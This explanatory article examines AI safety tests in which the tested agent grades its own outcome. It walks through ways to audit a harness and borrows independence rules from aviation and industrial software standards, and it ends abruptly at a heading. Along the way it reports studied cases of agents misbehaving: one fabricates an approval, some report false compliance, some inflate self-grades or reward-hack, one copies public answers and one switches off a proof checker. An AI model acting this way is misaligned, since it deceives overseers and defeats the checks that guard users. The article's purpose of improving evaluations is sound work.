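# When a system under test also grades its own safety outcome

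## How a tested system comes to grade itself

A safety test puts an AI system through prepared situations and marks each one as a pass or a fail, depending on whether the system behaved safely. Developers use the totals to decide whether to release the system, and customers and regulators use them to compare products. In many tests, the marks come directly or indirectly from the system being tested.

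Take a company that wants to know whether its mail-handling agent leaks confidential files. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act; this one can read an inbox, open attachments and send mail. The company's engineers write 500 situations in which a leak is tempting: a supplier wants a price list that the legal department has marked internal, or a stranger poses as a colleague writing from a private address. They instruct the agent to end each run with a short record of what it did, and one line of that record is either `policy_violation: true` or `policy_violation: false`. A script counts the lines. It finds 471 with `false`, and the company announces that the agent passed 94.2% of its leak tests. (The company and its numbers are imaginary.)

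A test like this should have five parts: a scenario, a tested system, evidence, a grader and a harness. The scenario here is the inbox, the request and the rules on confidential files. The tested system is the model together with its tools and any built-in guard. The run produces the evidence, and the grader, which can be code, a model or a person, uses it to reach a verdict of pass, fail or undecided. The harness is the software that sets up the test, runs it and stores the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, uses much the same division and splits the evidence into the transcript, which is everything the agent wrote and did during the run, and the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

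In the mail test, the mail server's log records the outcome by listing every message and attachment that went out, but nobody reads it. The script that counts lines copies a value from one place to another without comparing anything with the policy, so the test has no independent grader. Only the agent checked its conduct against the rules, and a pass means that it wrote `false`. The result is therefore a self-reported verdict, one whose value the tested system supplies or can set.

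### Four arrangements

The mail test is the most obvious case of a system grading itself. In other harnesses the problem is harder to see, and the tested system influences its own grade a little less directly.

**The system writes the verdict.** Ordinary agent software makes this easy. Browser Use's *output format*, a documentation page for a library of web-browsing agents, describes a function `is_successful()` that returns the agent's own assessment, and advises developers to verify important results in the destination system. If a harness author calls the function but skips that check, the agent grades itself, as in the mail test. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in August 2026, whose documentation calls completion "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. The harness does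 check which party is entitled to declare a job finished, but the paper points out that an authenticated self-report is still a self-report. Both products deal with whether a task is done, not whether it was done safely, but a developer could use the same design for safety by renaming a field.

After the run, the harness adds an explicit question about whether anything in it broke the confidentiality policy, and the same model answers in the same conversation. Its earlier words and justifications are still in its context when it answers. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied two versions of this set-up, one where the model rates an action in the same reply that produces it and one where it rates the action a turn later.

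**The same or a related model judges in a fresh conversation.** The harness opens a new session, pastes in the evidence and prompts a language model, called the judge, for a verdict. The judge does not see the action as its own earlier turn, but it has the same training as the agent, or similar training if it is a sibling from the same developer, and probably many of the same gaps.

**A separate grader relies on evidence the system could write.** The grader may be another company's model, fixed code or a careful person. Its weak point is the evidence it reads, which may be the agent's closing message, a log in the agent's own working folder or a note on a form. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put agents into simulated workplaces where finishing the job meant breaking a rule. One agent had to file a regulatory return that still lacked the finance chief's signature.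 It made up an email approval from the chief, recorded it in a note on the file, and sent the return to the regulator. An auditor who had only that file would have found the approval in order. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem because their scoring code ignores the agent's reports and checks the tools' audit logs and the state of the server after the run, both on a machine separate from the agent's work computer.

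The cases are ordered from the judge most closely related to the agent to the most distant, not by danger. A judge from the agent's own model family that reads the mail server's log may well do better than an outside judge that reads only the agent's summary.

### Why teams build harnesses this way

The obvious reason to let a system grade itself is cost. The `policy_violation` field comes free with every run, while any other grader has to be built and paid for. Anthropic rates code graders as fast and cheap but brittle when a valid result takes an unexpected form; model graders cost more and need calibration against people, and people are slow and expensive. Asking the system for a grade in the same conversation is a cheap compromise. Khullar and colleagues mention that it is simple and that a shared cache avoids reprocessing the conversation for one more question. A fresh judge has to read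 the whole transcript, which can be long. In the workplace simulations of Lee and colleagues, the median transcript of an agent that the harness kept pushing to finish was 169 KB. They scored all 13,968 runs with code and had a model classify a sample of 358.

Self-grading is also fast. The verdict is available as soon as the run ends, and developers who test every new version of an agent want it immediately.

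The more serious argument for letting a system grade itself is that it may have information that outside records lack. A mail log can show that a file went out, but not whether the agent picked the wrong attachment by accident or meant to send it, or whether in another run it considered a leak and decided against it. If models can observe their own internal states, the tested system can provide evidence that no other source can.

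Research is unsettled on whether models can accurately report their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to weigh the attributes of a choice by random amounts and then asked the models for those weights. The answers correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training, asked to guess, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not have supplied the answers. But the trained models may have recited a fact about their preferences stored during training, without observing anything in themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models can report their internal states accurately but do so inconsistently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results on privileged access mixed. It cites experiments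 in which researchers planted hints to the answer, and the models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning.

So there is a case for recording the agent's report of its intentions as one piece of evidence. The argument does not apply to whether a file left the company, which is what the mail test is meant to determine. That is not an internal state of the agent, and the server's log is better evidence of it.

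### The self-attested check

Bhardwaj and colleagues define the fault formally. A check on a subject *s* computes *Q*(*f*(*s*)), where *f* extracts a value and *Q* is the criterion that value must meet. The check is *self-attested* if *s* controls *f*(*s*), meaning that *s* can determine what *f* returns whether or not the property being checked holds. In the mail test, *s* is the agent, *f* reads the `policy_violation` field, and *Q* is "equals `false`". The property is that no confidential file left the company.

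They then prove that for any self-attested check, some subject passes the check but lacks the property. Their proof is that a subject lacking the property can set *f*(*s*) to any value that satisfies *Q*, and such a value exists unless every subject fails the check. In the mail test, this subject is an agent that sends out the price list and writes `false`.

This existence proof doesn't establish how often such a subject turns up. A scrupulous and competent agent could fill in the field correctly 500 times out of 500. But the pass itself isn't evidence that it did, because a leaking agent could have produced the same 500 lines. Evidence that the field is reliable has to come from outside the field.

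The proof is trivial once someone notices that the subject controls *f*, but this is hard to notice because `run.policy_violation` looks the same in source code whether the harness computed the value from the server log or copied it from the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three checks in their own software that relied on a value the subject controlled, in parts that shared no code. One enforced the rule that every passing verdict must come with a non-empty explanation. The code checked for emptiness by calling a method on the explanation object, so an empty object whose method returned "looks-fine" passed. The existing test for the rule called the same method and also passed. They distinguish this fault from checks that pass because evidence is missing, since requiring evidence to exist doesn't help when the subject wrote it.

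Three of the four arrangements fit the definition directly. The agent supplies the value when it fills in the field or answers the follow-up question, and it can do so when a separate grader reads a file the agent can edit. The fresh judge is harder to classify. If it reads the agent's summary, the agent strongly influences the answer. If it reads the server log, the check is not self-attested, but the judge may still repeat the agent's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish two kinds of independence, structural and statistical, and their proofs cover only the first. Structural independence means that the checker is a separate object that the worker cannot write to and that does not read the worker's account of itself. Statistical independence means that the checker and the worker do not tend to err on the same cases.

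### Honest error, bias and gaming

A self-reported verdict can be wrong because the system got the facts or the rule wrong. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four models as agents of a simulated bank that lets customers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. The models often miscounted the days and processed withdrawals that came too late. An agent that miscounts when it acts is likely to miscount again when asked whether it followed the rule. Huyut's data is consistent with this. In one version of the bank, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it went through. This cut overall violations from 9.6% to 6.4%, but the share of correct cases on the withdrawal rule was 66.7% with or without the reviewer.

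Sometimes the agent never had the relevant fact. Wu and Gong (2026) built 60 violation cases of this kind in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. The mail agent would lack such a fact if a file's confidential status appeared only in a register that the legal department doesn't share. The software also doesn't always return an error when the agent breaks a rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies airline service tasks in which the booking tool carries out any well-formed command, including ones the airline's policy forbids. Of the failures observed there, 78% were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but the transcript showed no sign of a problem.

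A model can also recognise a violation but rate it leniently because of bias. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In an email simulation similar to the mail test, Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure of documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure was presented as the model's own action. Even in a fresh conversation, a judge can show self-preference, the tendency to score its own model's outputs higher than their quality warrants.

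A system may also game its grade when a false verdict brings some advantage. It may do this deliberately, misreporting to reach a goal. Training can also produce gaming without anything like a plan, because rewarding good self-grades strengthens whatever produces them. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports that when a model's own grade sets its reward, inflating the grade brings more reward than honest work. The experiments covered only two small models and three tasks, and the models inflated their grades only under that explicit incentive. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a long training run in which a model learned from its own evaluations. Accuracy rose at first and later collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that drew a "Yes" from the evaluator. Adding known correct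 answers for as little as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

It is often hard to tell from a single false record which of these produced it. One agent in the study by Lee and colleagues sent a public status update to 6,412 email subscribers without the required sign-off, then listed the update in its report as a draft still awaiting sign-off. This looks like a lie and may be one, but Huyut found similar contradictions with a more mundane explanation. In one of his set-ups, the model wrote a list of actions and then a message to the customer in a single reply. In several episodes, it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message and told the customer that the withdrawal was impossible, although it had already ordered the withdrawal in the list.

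The right fix depends on the cause. Asking the question in a fresh conversation helps against self-attribution bias, but not when the model lacks a fact it needs. If the system is gaming the grade, the harness has to stop it from controlling the value. Once training starts to reward favorable verdicts, error rates measured earlier no longer hold.

### Catch rate, false pass rate and false alarm rate

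Suppose the company now has someone check every attachment in the mail server's log for all 500 runs against the legal department's register. This gives each run a reference label, the best available independent record of what happened. There were 50 leaks.

| | Agent wrote `true` | Agent wrote `false` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File leaked | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| No leak | 9 | 441 | 450 |

The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the grader fails, here 20 of 50, or 40%. The false pass rate is the share of real violations that the grader passes, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The two add up to 100% as long as every run gets a pass or a fail. If 5 of the 30 runs with missed leaks had crashed without a record and the harness had marked them undecided, the catch rate would still be 40%, but the false pass rate would be 50%. The false alarm rate is the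 share of safe runs that the grader fails, here 9 of 450, or 2%.

The company reported violations in 5.8% of runs, but the true figure is 10%. The agent's field agrees with the reference label in 461 of 500 runs (92.2%). An agent that always wrote `false` would agree in 90% of runs and catch no violations, so agreement is a weak measure when most runs are safe. Neither the rate of missed violations nor the rate of false alarms is enough on its own because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues note, a checker can avoid all misses by rejecting everything or all false alarms by accepting everything.

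Two of the studies allow a rough estimate of how often self-grading would miss a violation. Huyut had 287 episodes with a violation, and in 26.1% of them two judge models agreed that the agent's message denied the action it had just carried out. A grader that read only the messages would have recorded these as correct refusals, so its false pass rate would have been at least about a quarter. The customer's scripted reply presupposed a refusal, which may have invited some of the denials. Lee and colleagues had a judge model sort the final reports from 178 runs with a violation, produced by twelve models. Two models falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 and 12 of 19 runs. Among the models with more than one run, two never did, in 10 and 5 runs. Over all twelve, 60 reports claimed compliance and 67 disclosed the violation, with or without an excuse, while most of the rest described the action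 without calling it a violation. A harness that failed only the runs with a disclosure would have had a catch rate of 38%. The sample contains only violations that appeared when the harness pressed the agent to finish, so the figure may not apply to agents working without that pressure.

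## Tracing where a verdict comes from

The mail company learned that its agent's field caught only 40% of leaks after someone checked 500 runs by hand. It could have traced the published figure back through its own harness and learned much earlier that the field was weak evidence, without rerunning the agent.

### Walking back from the published figure

The procedure works on any harness whose code and stored records the auditor can read.

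1. Write the published figure as a formula. A percentage has a numerator and a denominator, and each needs its own trace.
2. Find the code that produces each value and list its inputs. Do the same for those inputs, and stop only at something that no code in the harness computes, such as a log, a file, a setting or a person's entry.
3. List every party that could have written each of these. Go by permissions, not by which party normally writes there.
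4. Work out what verdict the harness would record if the value were missing or empty.
5. Wherever the tested system could have written the value, look for another source for the same fact that it could not have written.

For the mail test the trace is short:

| Value | Where the harness gets it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 471 divided by 500 | The reporting script |
| 471 | Number of records that contain `false` | The counting script |
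| Each `false` | Last line of the agent's record of the run | The agent |
| 500 | Number of records the script finds | The agent, which can end a run without a record |

The numerator comes from the agent's own record, as expected, but the denominator is also flawed because the script counts the records it finds instead of the scenarios it started. An agent that left no record for 20 of the 29 runs in which it wrote `true` would raise its score to 471 out of 480, or 98.1%.

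A trace often has to go past the grader's code to the settings and files that the grader loads. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The grader ran in a separate environment, but it rebuilt the whole project from the agent's submitted changes. Those changes included a debugging option that switches off Lean's central check, so an invalid proof earned full marks. An auditor who confirmed only that the grader ran separately would have missed that one of its settings came from the agent.

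The trace shows who could have written a value, but not who did. In another task from the same benchmark, agents had to match customer records, and the correct answers were on a public website. One agent built a matching program from the records it had been given, and another copied the answers. Both got full marks. Zheng and colleagues therefore use separate verdicts for runs where a forbidden route existed and runs where the agent tried or took it. The two could be distinguished with 96% accuracy from test infrastructure records, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts.

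The copied answers also show a limit of checking outcomes. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) points out that a benchmark can verify that a result occurred without establishing what information the agent used to get there. The mail test would have this gap if the agent could open the scenario file and see which requests were bait. The server log would correctly show no leak, but that would be weak evidence of what the agent does with real mail.

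### Checks that pass on missing evidence

Step 4 is needed because many checks pass when there is nothing to check. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such checks vacuous. In one of their own products, an agent had to repair a ledger whose transactions did not reconcile. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because both totals are zero and no transaction lacks a category, so the easiest way to pass was to delete every row. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but no code enforced this.

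Let *P* be the property that the check tests on the files the agent may change. The check is vacuous if *P*(∅) is true, where ∅ is the state with those files absent or empty. An agent that deletes those files then passes on its first attempt.

Reviewers who read line by line miss the fault because each condition is right on its own. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous checks in code that had passed review and shipped, and 14 vacuous tests in their own test suite. Three of those tests were supposed to guard security, but they still passed after a stub that did nothing replaced the software that registers tools.

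Sometimes a check finds nothing because of how it searches. Another of their checks was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from a file of known law reporters, the series in which courts' decisions appear, and looked up every citation that matched. If an invented case cited a reporter missing from the file, the pattern didn't match it, so the check found no citations to look up and passed the document. A leak detector that searches the mail log for file names in the legal department's register would likewise miss any file the agent renamed.

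The remedy is to require that the evidence exists before testing it. For the ledger, Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded the identifiers of the original transactions and made the check confirm that all of them were still there, which also catches an agent that deletes only the problematic ones. Deciding how much evidence to require takes judgement, since too high a minimum rejects legitimate work. In the mail test, the harness could send a message at the start and end of each run and require both to appear in the log.

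The remedy for a self-attested check is instead to consult a value that the agent does not control, such as the server log. Bhardwaj and colleagues state the rule as "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". They had broken it in their own results log, which recorded the name of the check that decided each run. The software took that name from the check itself, which could have returned any name. In the repaired version, the harness supplies the name, which it already has from looking up the check.

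Simulated services can also break the rule. A test of their installer used a fake system that accepted every installation. Many real systems refuse that kind of installation, so the test kept passing while the installer failed for users. A fake server in a mail harness needs to refuse whatever the real one refuses.

### Ten claimed fixes

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, applied the second remedy to an agent's claims about its own repairs. On a platform shared by 19 agents, a coordinating agent announced software fixes and declared that they had passed verification. Ten of the announcements named a change to a particular file. Lei and Lei searched each file for the protective code the agent said it had added, and four of the ten announcements failed this check.

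The failures are less damning than they sound, because the protective code existed somewhere in all four cases. In two cases it was in a different file from the one named. In the third it was in a file with the right name but in a directory outside the search. In the fourth it was within the area searched, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own failing verdict because nobody had documented the rule behind it. The agent may have put the code in the wrong place or reported the wrong location, and the files alone don't show which.

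A second criterion in the study required that the file had changed at or after the time of the announcement. Three claims failed it, but an agent that repaired a file and then announced the repair would fail it too.

Ten claims from one system can't establish how often agents misreport. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 12% to 74%. But Lei and Lei describe them as every such claim on the platform, so there is no basis for extending the figure to other systems. They also operate the agent they checked, and they read the code without testing whether the protections worked. The case does show that checking the location cited in an agent's report can reveal a discrepancy that isn't apparent from the report alone. Nobody could reproduce one of the verdicts, which is a reason to store the exact rule with every verdict so that the next auditor can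 trace it.

### A guard that sets its own denominator

Sometimes the tested system decides which cases count, even though it never writes a verdict. Suppose an agent has a built-in guard that inspects incoming messages and blocks those it flags as attacks. A tester sends 200 attacks. The guard flags 120 of them and blocks all 120, and its dashboard reports that it blocked 100% of attacks.

The dashboard's 100% is the number of messages the guard blocked divided by the number it flagged, and both counts come from the guard. The tester knows there were 200 attacks, so the true figure is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The dashboard's figure leaves out the attacks the guard missed, however many there are. If a later version flagged only 20 of the 200 attacks and blocked all 20, the dashboard would still show 100%, but the true figure would be 10%.

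The model may have ignored some of the 80 attacks that got through. Counting the attacks that succeeded requires checking what the agent did, and measuring how often the guard blocks harmless messages requires testing it on harmless messages. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared a guard's verdicts with separate labels for each scenario, so an attack the guard missed counted as an error. The verdict matched the label in 95.0% of 300 scenarios.

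Published benchmarks can have a milder version of this fault. InjecAgent plants instructions in the results that an agent's tools return and measures how often the agent resists them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran it on 22 models and computed the score under three rules for outputs that the scorer could not use:

| Model | Valid outputs | Resisted, valid outputs only | Invalid counted as safe | Invalid counted as successful attack |
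|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 73.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 of 300 | 71.0% | 71.3% | 70.3% |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash if invalid outputs count as safe, and far less safe under either of the other rules. Its behaviour is the same in every column. This can happen without the tested system gaming the evaluation, since a weak model that often produces malformed output will reduce the number of outputs it is scored on.

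### Attempted and completed violations

A harness can read the right evidence and still apply a scoring rule that hides failures. Wang and colleagues found such a rule in AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful multi-step tasks. AgentHarm's score is the average share of each task's grading criteria that the agent met, and Wang and colleagues subtract it from one to get a safety score. A separate flag records whether the agent refused, but it does not affect either score. An agent that tries to complete a harmful task and fails can therefore get the same safety score as one that refuses.

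Of the 18 models compared, Llama-3.1-8B, the model with all the malformed outputs, had the highest safety score, 0.89. The score doesn't distinguish between refusing the tasks and failing at them. It does seem to measure more than incompetence, though, because across 19 models, after an adjustment for general knowledge, it correlated at 0.72 with how well the models withstood a separate set of harmful requests.

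Counting attempted violations separately from completed ones helps show whether a safe outcome came from the model or from a block on its actions. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models a tool for moving money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. One version of the bank blocked prohibited transfers and recorded the attempts, while the other let them go through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases with blocking and completed one in 41% of cases without it. When the model could only answer in text, it never advised breaking the rules.

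Yu and colleagues interpret the gap between 82% and 41% as violations that enforcement suppressed. Their design doesn't support this, because the 41% comes from runs in which the bank blocked nothing. The model may have behaved differently in the two versions. In the example they print, it tried a single transfer of $2,000 in the bank with blocking and made two transfers of $1,000 in the bank without it. The study also covers only two older models and one kind of task. It does show that a grader reading only the account balances in the blocking bank would have missed most or all of the attempts.

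The harness should store both completed and attempted leaks, because the right count depends on what the mail company wants to know. If the company ships the agent with an outgoing-mail filter, completed leaks describe the product its customers get. Attempts show how much that product relies on the filter and what would happen if the filter missed something.

### Three dummy subjects

A reviewer can miss faults like these when reading code, so it helps to run a few fake agents with known correct verdicts through the harness. Each takes a few lines of code and needs no model.

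| Dummy subject | What it does in the mail test | Correct verdict | Likely fault if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports a pass | Writes `policy_violation: false` and takes no other action | Undecided | The harness trusts the agent's report |
| Does nothing | Ends the run at once and writes no report | Undecided | The harness counts inaction or missing evidence as safety |
| Violates and reports a pass | Mails the price list to the supplier and writes `false` | Fail | The harness never compares what happened with the policy |

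The mail test as the company built it would pass both dummies that write `false`.

An agent that does nothing can pass many tasks even when the grading evidence is sound. τ-bench tests customer-service agents and grades them mainly on the final state of a database. In some tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks.

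Real systems can come close to this dummy. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested a defence that wraps a warning around the agent's task. With one model, it stopped 110 attacks that had previously succeeded. In 76 of them the agent made no tool calls, but the benchmark still counted these as thwarted attacks. Across the test, the share of cases with any tool call fell from 94.6% to 40.8%.

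Evaluators differ on how to score inaction. Bounite and Iklassov accept that an attack on an idle agent has failed, but they publish the success rate alongside the share of cases in which the agent acted. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that needs the same skills. A task counts towards a system's safety score only if the system completes the twin in all four tries. The dummy that does nothing would complete no twins and get no safety score, so "undecided" is the right entry for it in the table. An agent that completes the twin but holds back on the risky task can earn a pass. An agent that fails the twin may have been unable to do it or may have refused a harmless request, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

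The set also needs a run that should pass, such as one in which an agent answers a supplier with a file it may share, because a harness that never passes anything would pass none of the dummies. The probe of τ-bench similarly replayed a stored successful run, which scored 1.0, and then the same run with one database entry corrupted, which scored 0. Feng and colleagues first tried their tasks on a small model, looking for a run in which it caused the harm and a run in which it completed the twin. Without the harmful run, an agent might be scored as safe only because the harm was impossible in that test.

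The dummies catch gross faults. If a harness marks the third one as a failure, it can detect one blatant leak, but that is little evidence of how often it would catch subtler ones.

### When the evidence is missing

Bounite and Iklassov also had four runs in which a formatting error made the model server reject all 400 requests. No request reached a model, but the benchmark reported that 0% of attacks had succeeded. It had only two verdicts and no way to record that an attack had never run.

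Partial failures are harder to notice. With another defence, the server rejected up to 71 of 400 cases for one model. The benchmark's attack success rate was 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, so the defence appeared to have little effect. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng and colleagues mark a run as unresolved, with no credit for safety, when the safety evidence is missing or the detector fails. Proven harm takes precedence over everything else, so an agent that leaks a file and then crashes still fails. In *BenchShield*, Zheng and colleagues use a separate "Inconclusive" verdict for missing or contradictory evidence and keep it apart from the task's own score. They also require that crashes, timeouts, malformed output and skipped steps never count as acceptance.

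Counting these runs as passes would be inaccurate and, worse, would make destroying the evidence a way to pass, just as deleting the ledger was. Counting them all as failures would attribute the tester's faults to the tested system. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a log that recorded an agent as having used up all its attempts and failed, when a missing setting had prevented it from ever starting. If other records prove that the agent deleted the log, that may be a violation in its own right, and the run can fail on that ground. Otherwise the correct verdict is "undecided".

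The rule has to hold in every script between the grader and the published figure. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn about verification programs that return a success code when their check was inconclusive, because the next program then records a pass. Yang wrote 13 automated tests to make sure that when the guard fails internally, it requests a review and never grants permission.

Undecided runs also belong in the published result. Suppose the mail server's log is missing for 20 of the 500 runs and shows a leak in 46 of the other 480. The leak rate is then between 46 out of 500 (9.2%) and 66 out of 500 (13.2%). The company could quote 9.6%, the rate among the 480, only by assuming that leaks were equally common in the runs without a log, which is a poor assumption if the agent could have stopped the logging. If an ordinary fault in the harness caused the gap, the company can fix the fault and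 rerun those 20 scenarios.

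## How independent a checker must be: rules from software verification

Once the mail company knows that its agent wrote its own passes, it can have another checker examine the mail server's log. The checker could be another copy of the same model, a colleague from a different team or an outside firm, which differ widely in price. Engineers who build software for aircraft, factories and spacecraft have had rules for this choice for decades. Those rules concern people who check programs, so some must be adapted to a model that checks another model.

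### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012 is a standard for software verification published by IEEE, a professional association of engineers. An annex to the IEEE (2005) edition divides independence into three parts.

*Technical independence* means the checkers took no part in building the software and work out for themselves what it should do. They use their own tools where they can. If they share a tool with the developers, they have to test it first, because a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the software. *Managerial independence* means a separate organisation runs the check. It chooses what to examine and when, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. *Financial independence* means the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so they can't cut the check short by moving the money elsewhere.

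The annex rates five common ways of organising the work:

| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
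| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not the people who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who check that the team follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Internal checkers have the advantage of already knowing the system, but they may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, and they may hold back under pressure from their peers. IEEE therefore ties the form of independence to the software's integrity level, which runs from 1 to 4 and depends on how bad an error's consequences would be and how often the conditions for it arise. Regulations generally require the classical form at level 4, where an error could cause deaths or extensive financial loss. The modified form suits level 3.

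In the mail test, a leaked price list would cause some financial loss, which the annex classes as "marginal". If tempting requests would probably turn up in ordinary use, the level is 2 or 3. If identical software handled merger plans, it could cause a major loss, and the same likelihood would put it at level 3 or 4.

A later edition, IEEE (2012), kept annexes on both subjects. IEEE (2025) has since replaced it, so anyone who has to comply today needs the exact wording from the 2025 edition.

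Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapt the three parts to software agents. For them, technical independence means the checking model doesn't see the working agent's conversation or reasoning, and it may also be a different model. Managerial independence means the agent's own control loop doesn't start, configure or stop the checker. They replace the budget with incentives, asking that the checker's objective not depend on the agent's success. By this standard, if the mail agent calls a judge as a tool and writes its prompt, the judge lacks managerial independence even if it comes from another company.

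### Levels of independence in aviation and industry

DO-178C is the guidance that US and European authorities recognise for software on airliners. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, and gives each level a list of objectives. Developers must meet some of these "with independence".

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Needing independence (Rapita Systems) | Needing independence (other tallies) |
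|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals and the higher tally come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a web page by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. Holloway counts 63 objectives at Level C in the NASA paper *Making the Implicit Explicit*. Other published tallies of the objectives that need independence are three lower at every level. The difference may be the three objectives on dealing with the certifying authority, which are the same from Level D to Level A.

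The lower tally fits *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon find 13 verification objectives that need independence at Level B, including that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. The other five objectives that need independence at that level concern quality assurance, which checks that the team followed its plans and standards. In the lower tally, only quality assurance needs independence at Levels C and D, so developers may verify their own code at those levels. Developers have no objectives to meet at Level E.

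Even at Level A, fewer than half of the objectives need independence. For those that do, the official companion document to DO-178C requires only that a suitable tool or someone other than the developer does the check, according to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, another vendor's paper. That person can work for the same company and report to the same manager. The purpose is to stop a single misreading of the requirements from getting into both the software and its tests. The person who writes the code therefore can't write the tests of its detailed requirements, but may write tests of the broader ones, which are usually developed more collaboratively.

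IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems in industry, goes further and asks for a separate department or organisation when the stakes are high. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. A SIL 4 function that runs continuously may fail dangerously no more than about once in 100 million hours. The standard sets the minimum independence of whoever judges whether the function is safe enough:

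| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or an independent department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department or an independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

An independent person is separate from the work being assessed and has no direct responsibility for it. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter of the two entries applies if the developer has little experience with similar designs, or if the design or technology is unusually complex or new. A large company can use its own staff as the independent organisation if they have separate management and resources. These rules don't cover functions that need less than SIL 1.

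### Why the requirement rises with severity

In *What is DO-178B?*, a page on the previous edition of the aviation guidance, AdaCore describes the aim as confidence in proportion to how critical a component is. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain why independence in particular should increase with criticality. Holloway and Graydon looked for the official reasons and mostly didn't find any. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all of its objectives were needed, but they disagreed about why, and even more about which objectives should apply at which levels.

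Cost is one reason to require more independence when a fault would do more damage. Suppose an independent check costs $20,000 more than a self-report and has a 5% chance of catching a fault that the self-report would miss. The check pays for itself if the fault would do more than $400,000 of damage. If the fault would cost only $10,000 to fix, the developer might as well rely on the self-report and fix the fault when it appears.

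That only works if the problem appears, and severe failures are supposed to be too rare for that. Rapita Systems lists a maximum failure rate of one in a billion hours for Level A and about one in 100,000 hours for Level D. At those rates, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have about 30 Level D failures a year and one Level A failure about every 333 years. Operators therefore find out whether a Level D self-assessment was wrong with little harm done, while a wrong Level A assessment could go unnoticed until people die. The pressure to pass is also likely to grow with the stakes, since the most critical systems tend to be the most expensive to delay.

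These requirements assume that someone has assigned the software the right level. DO-178C leaves that to a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft, and Holloway and Graydon warn that critical errors are more likely to slip through if the assigned level is too low. The level also determines how much independence the standard requires, so a developer who can choose the level controls that requirement too.

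### NASA's independent verification programme

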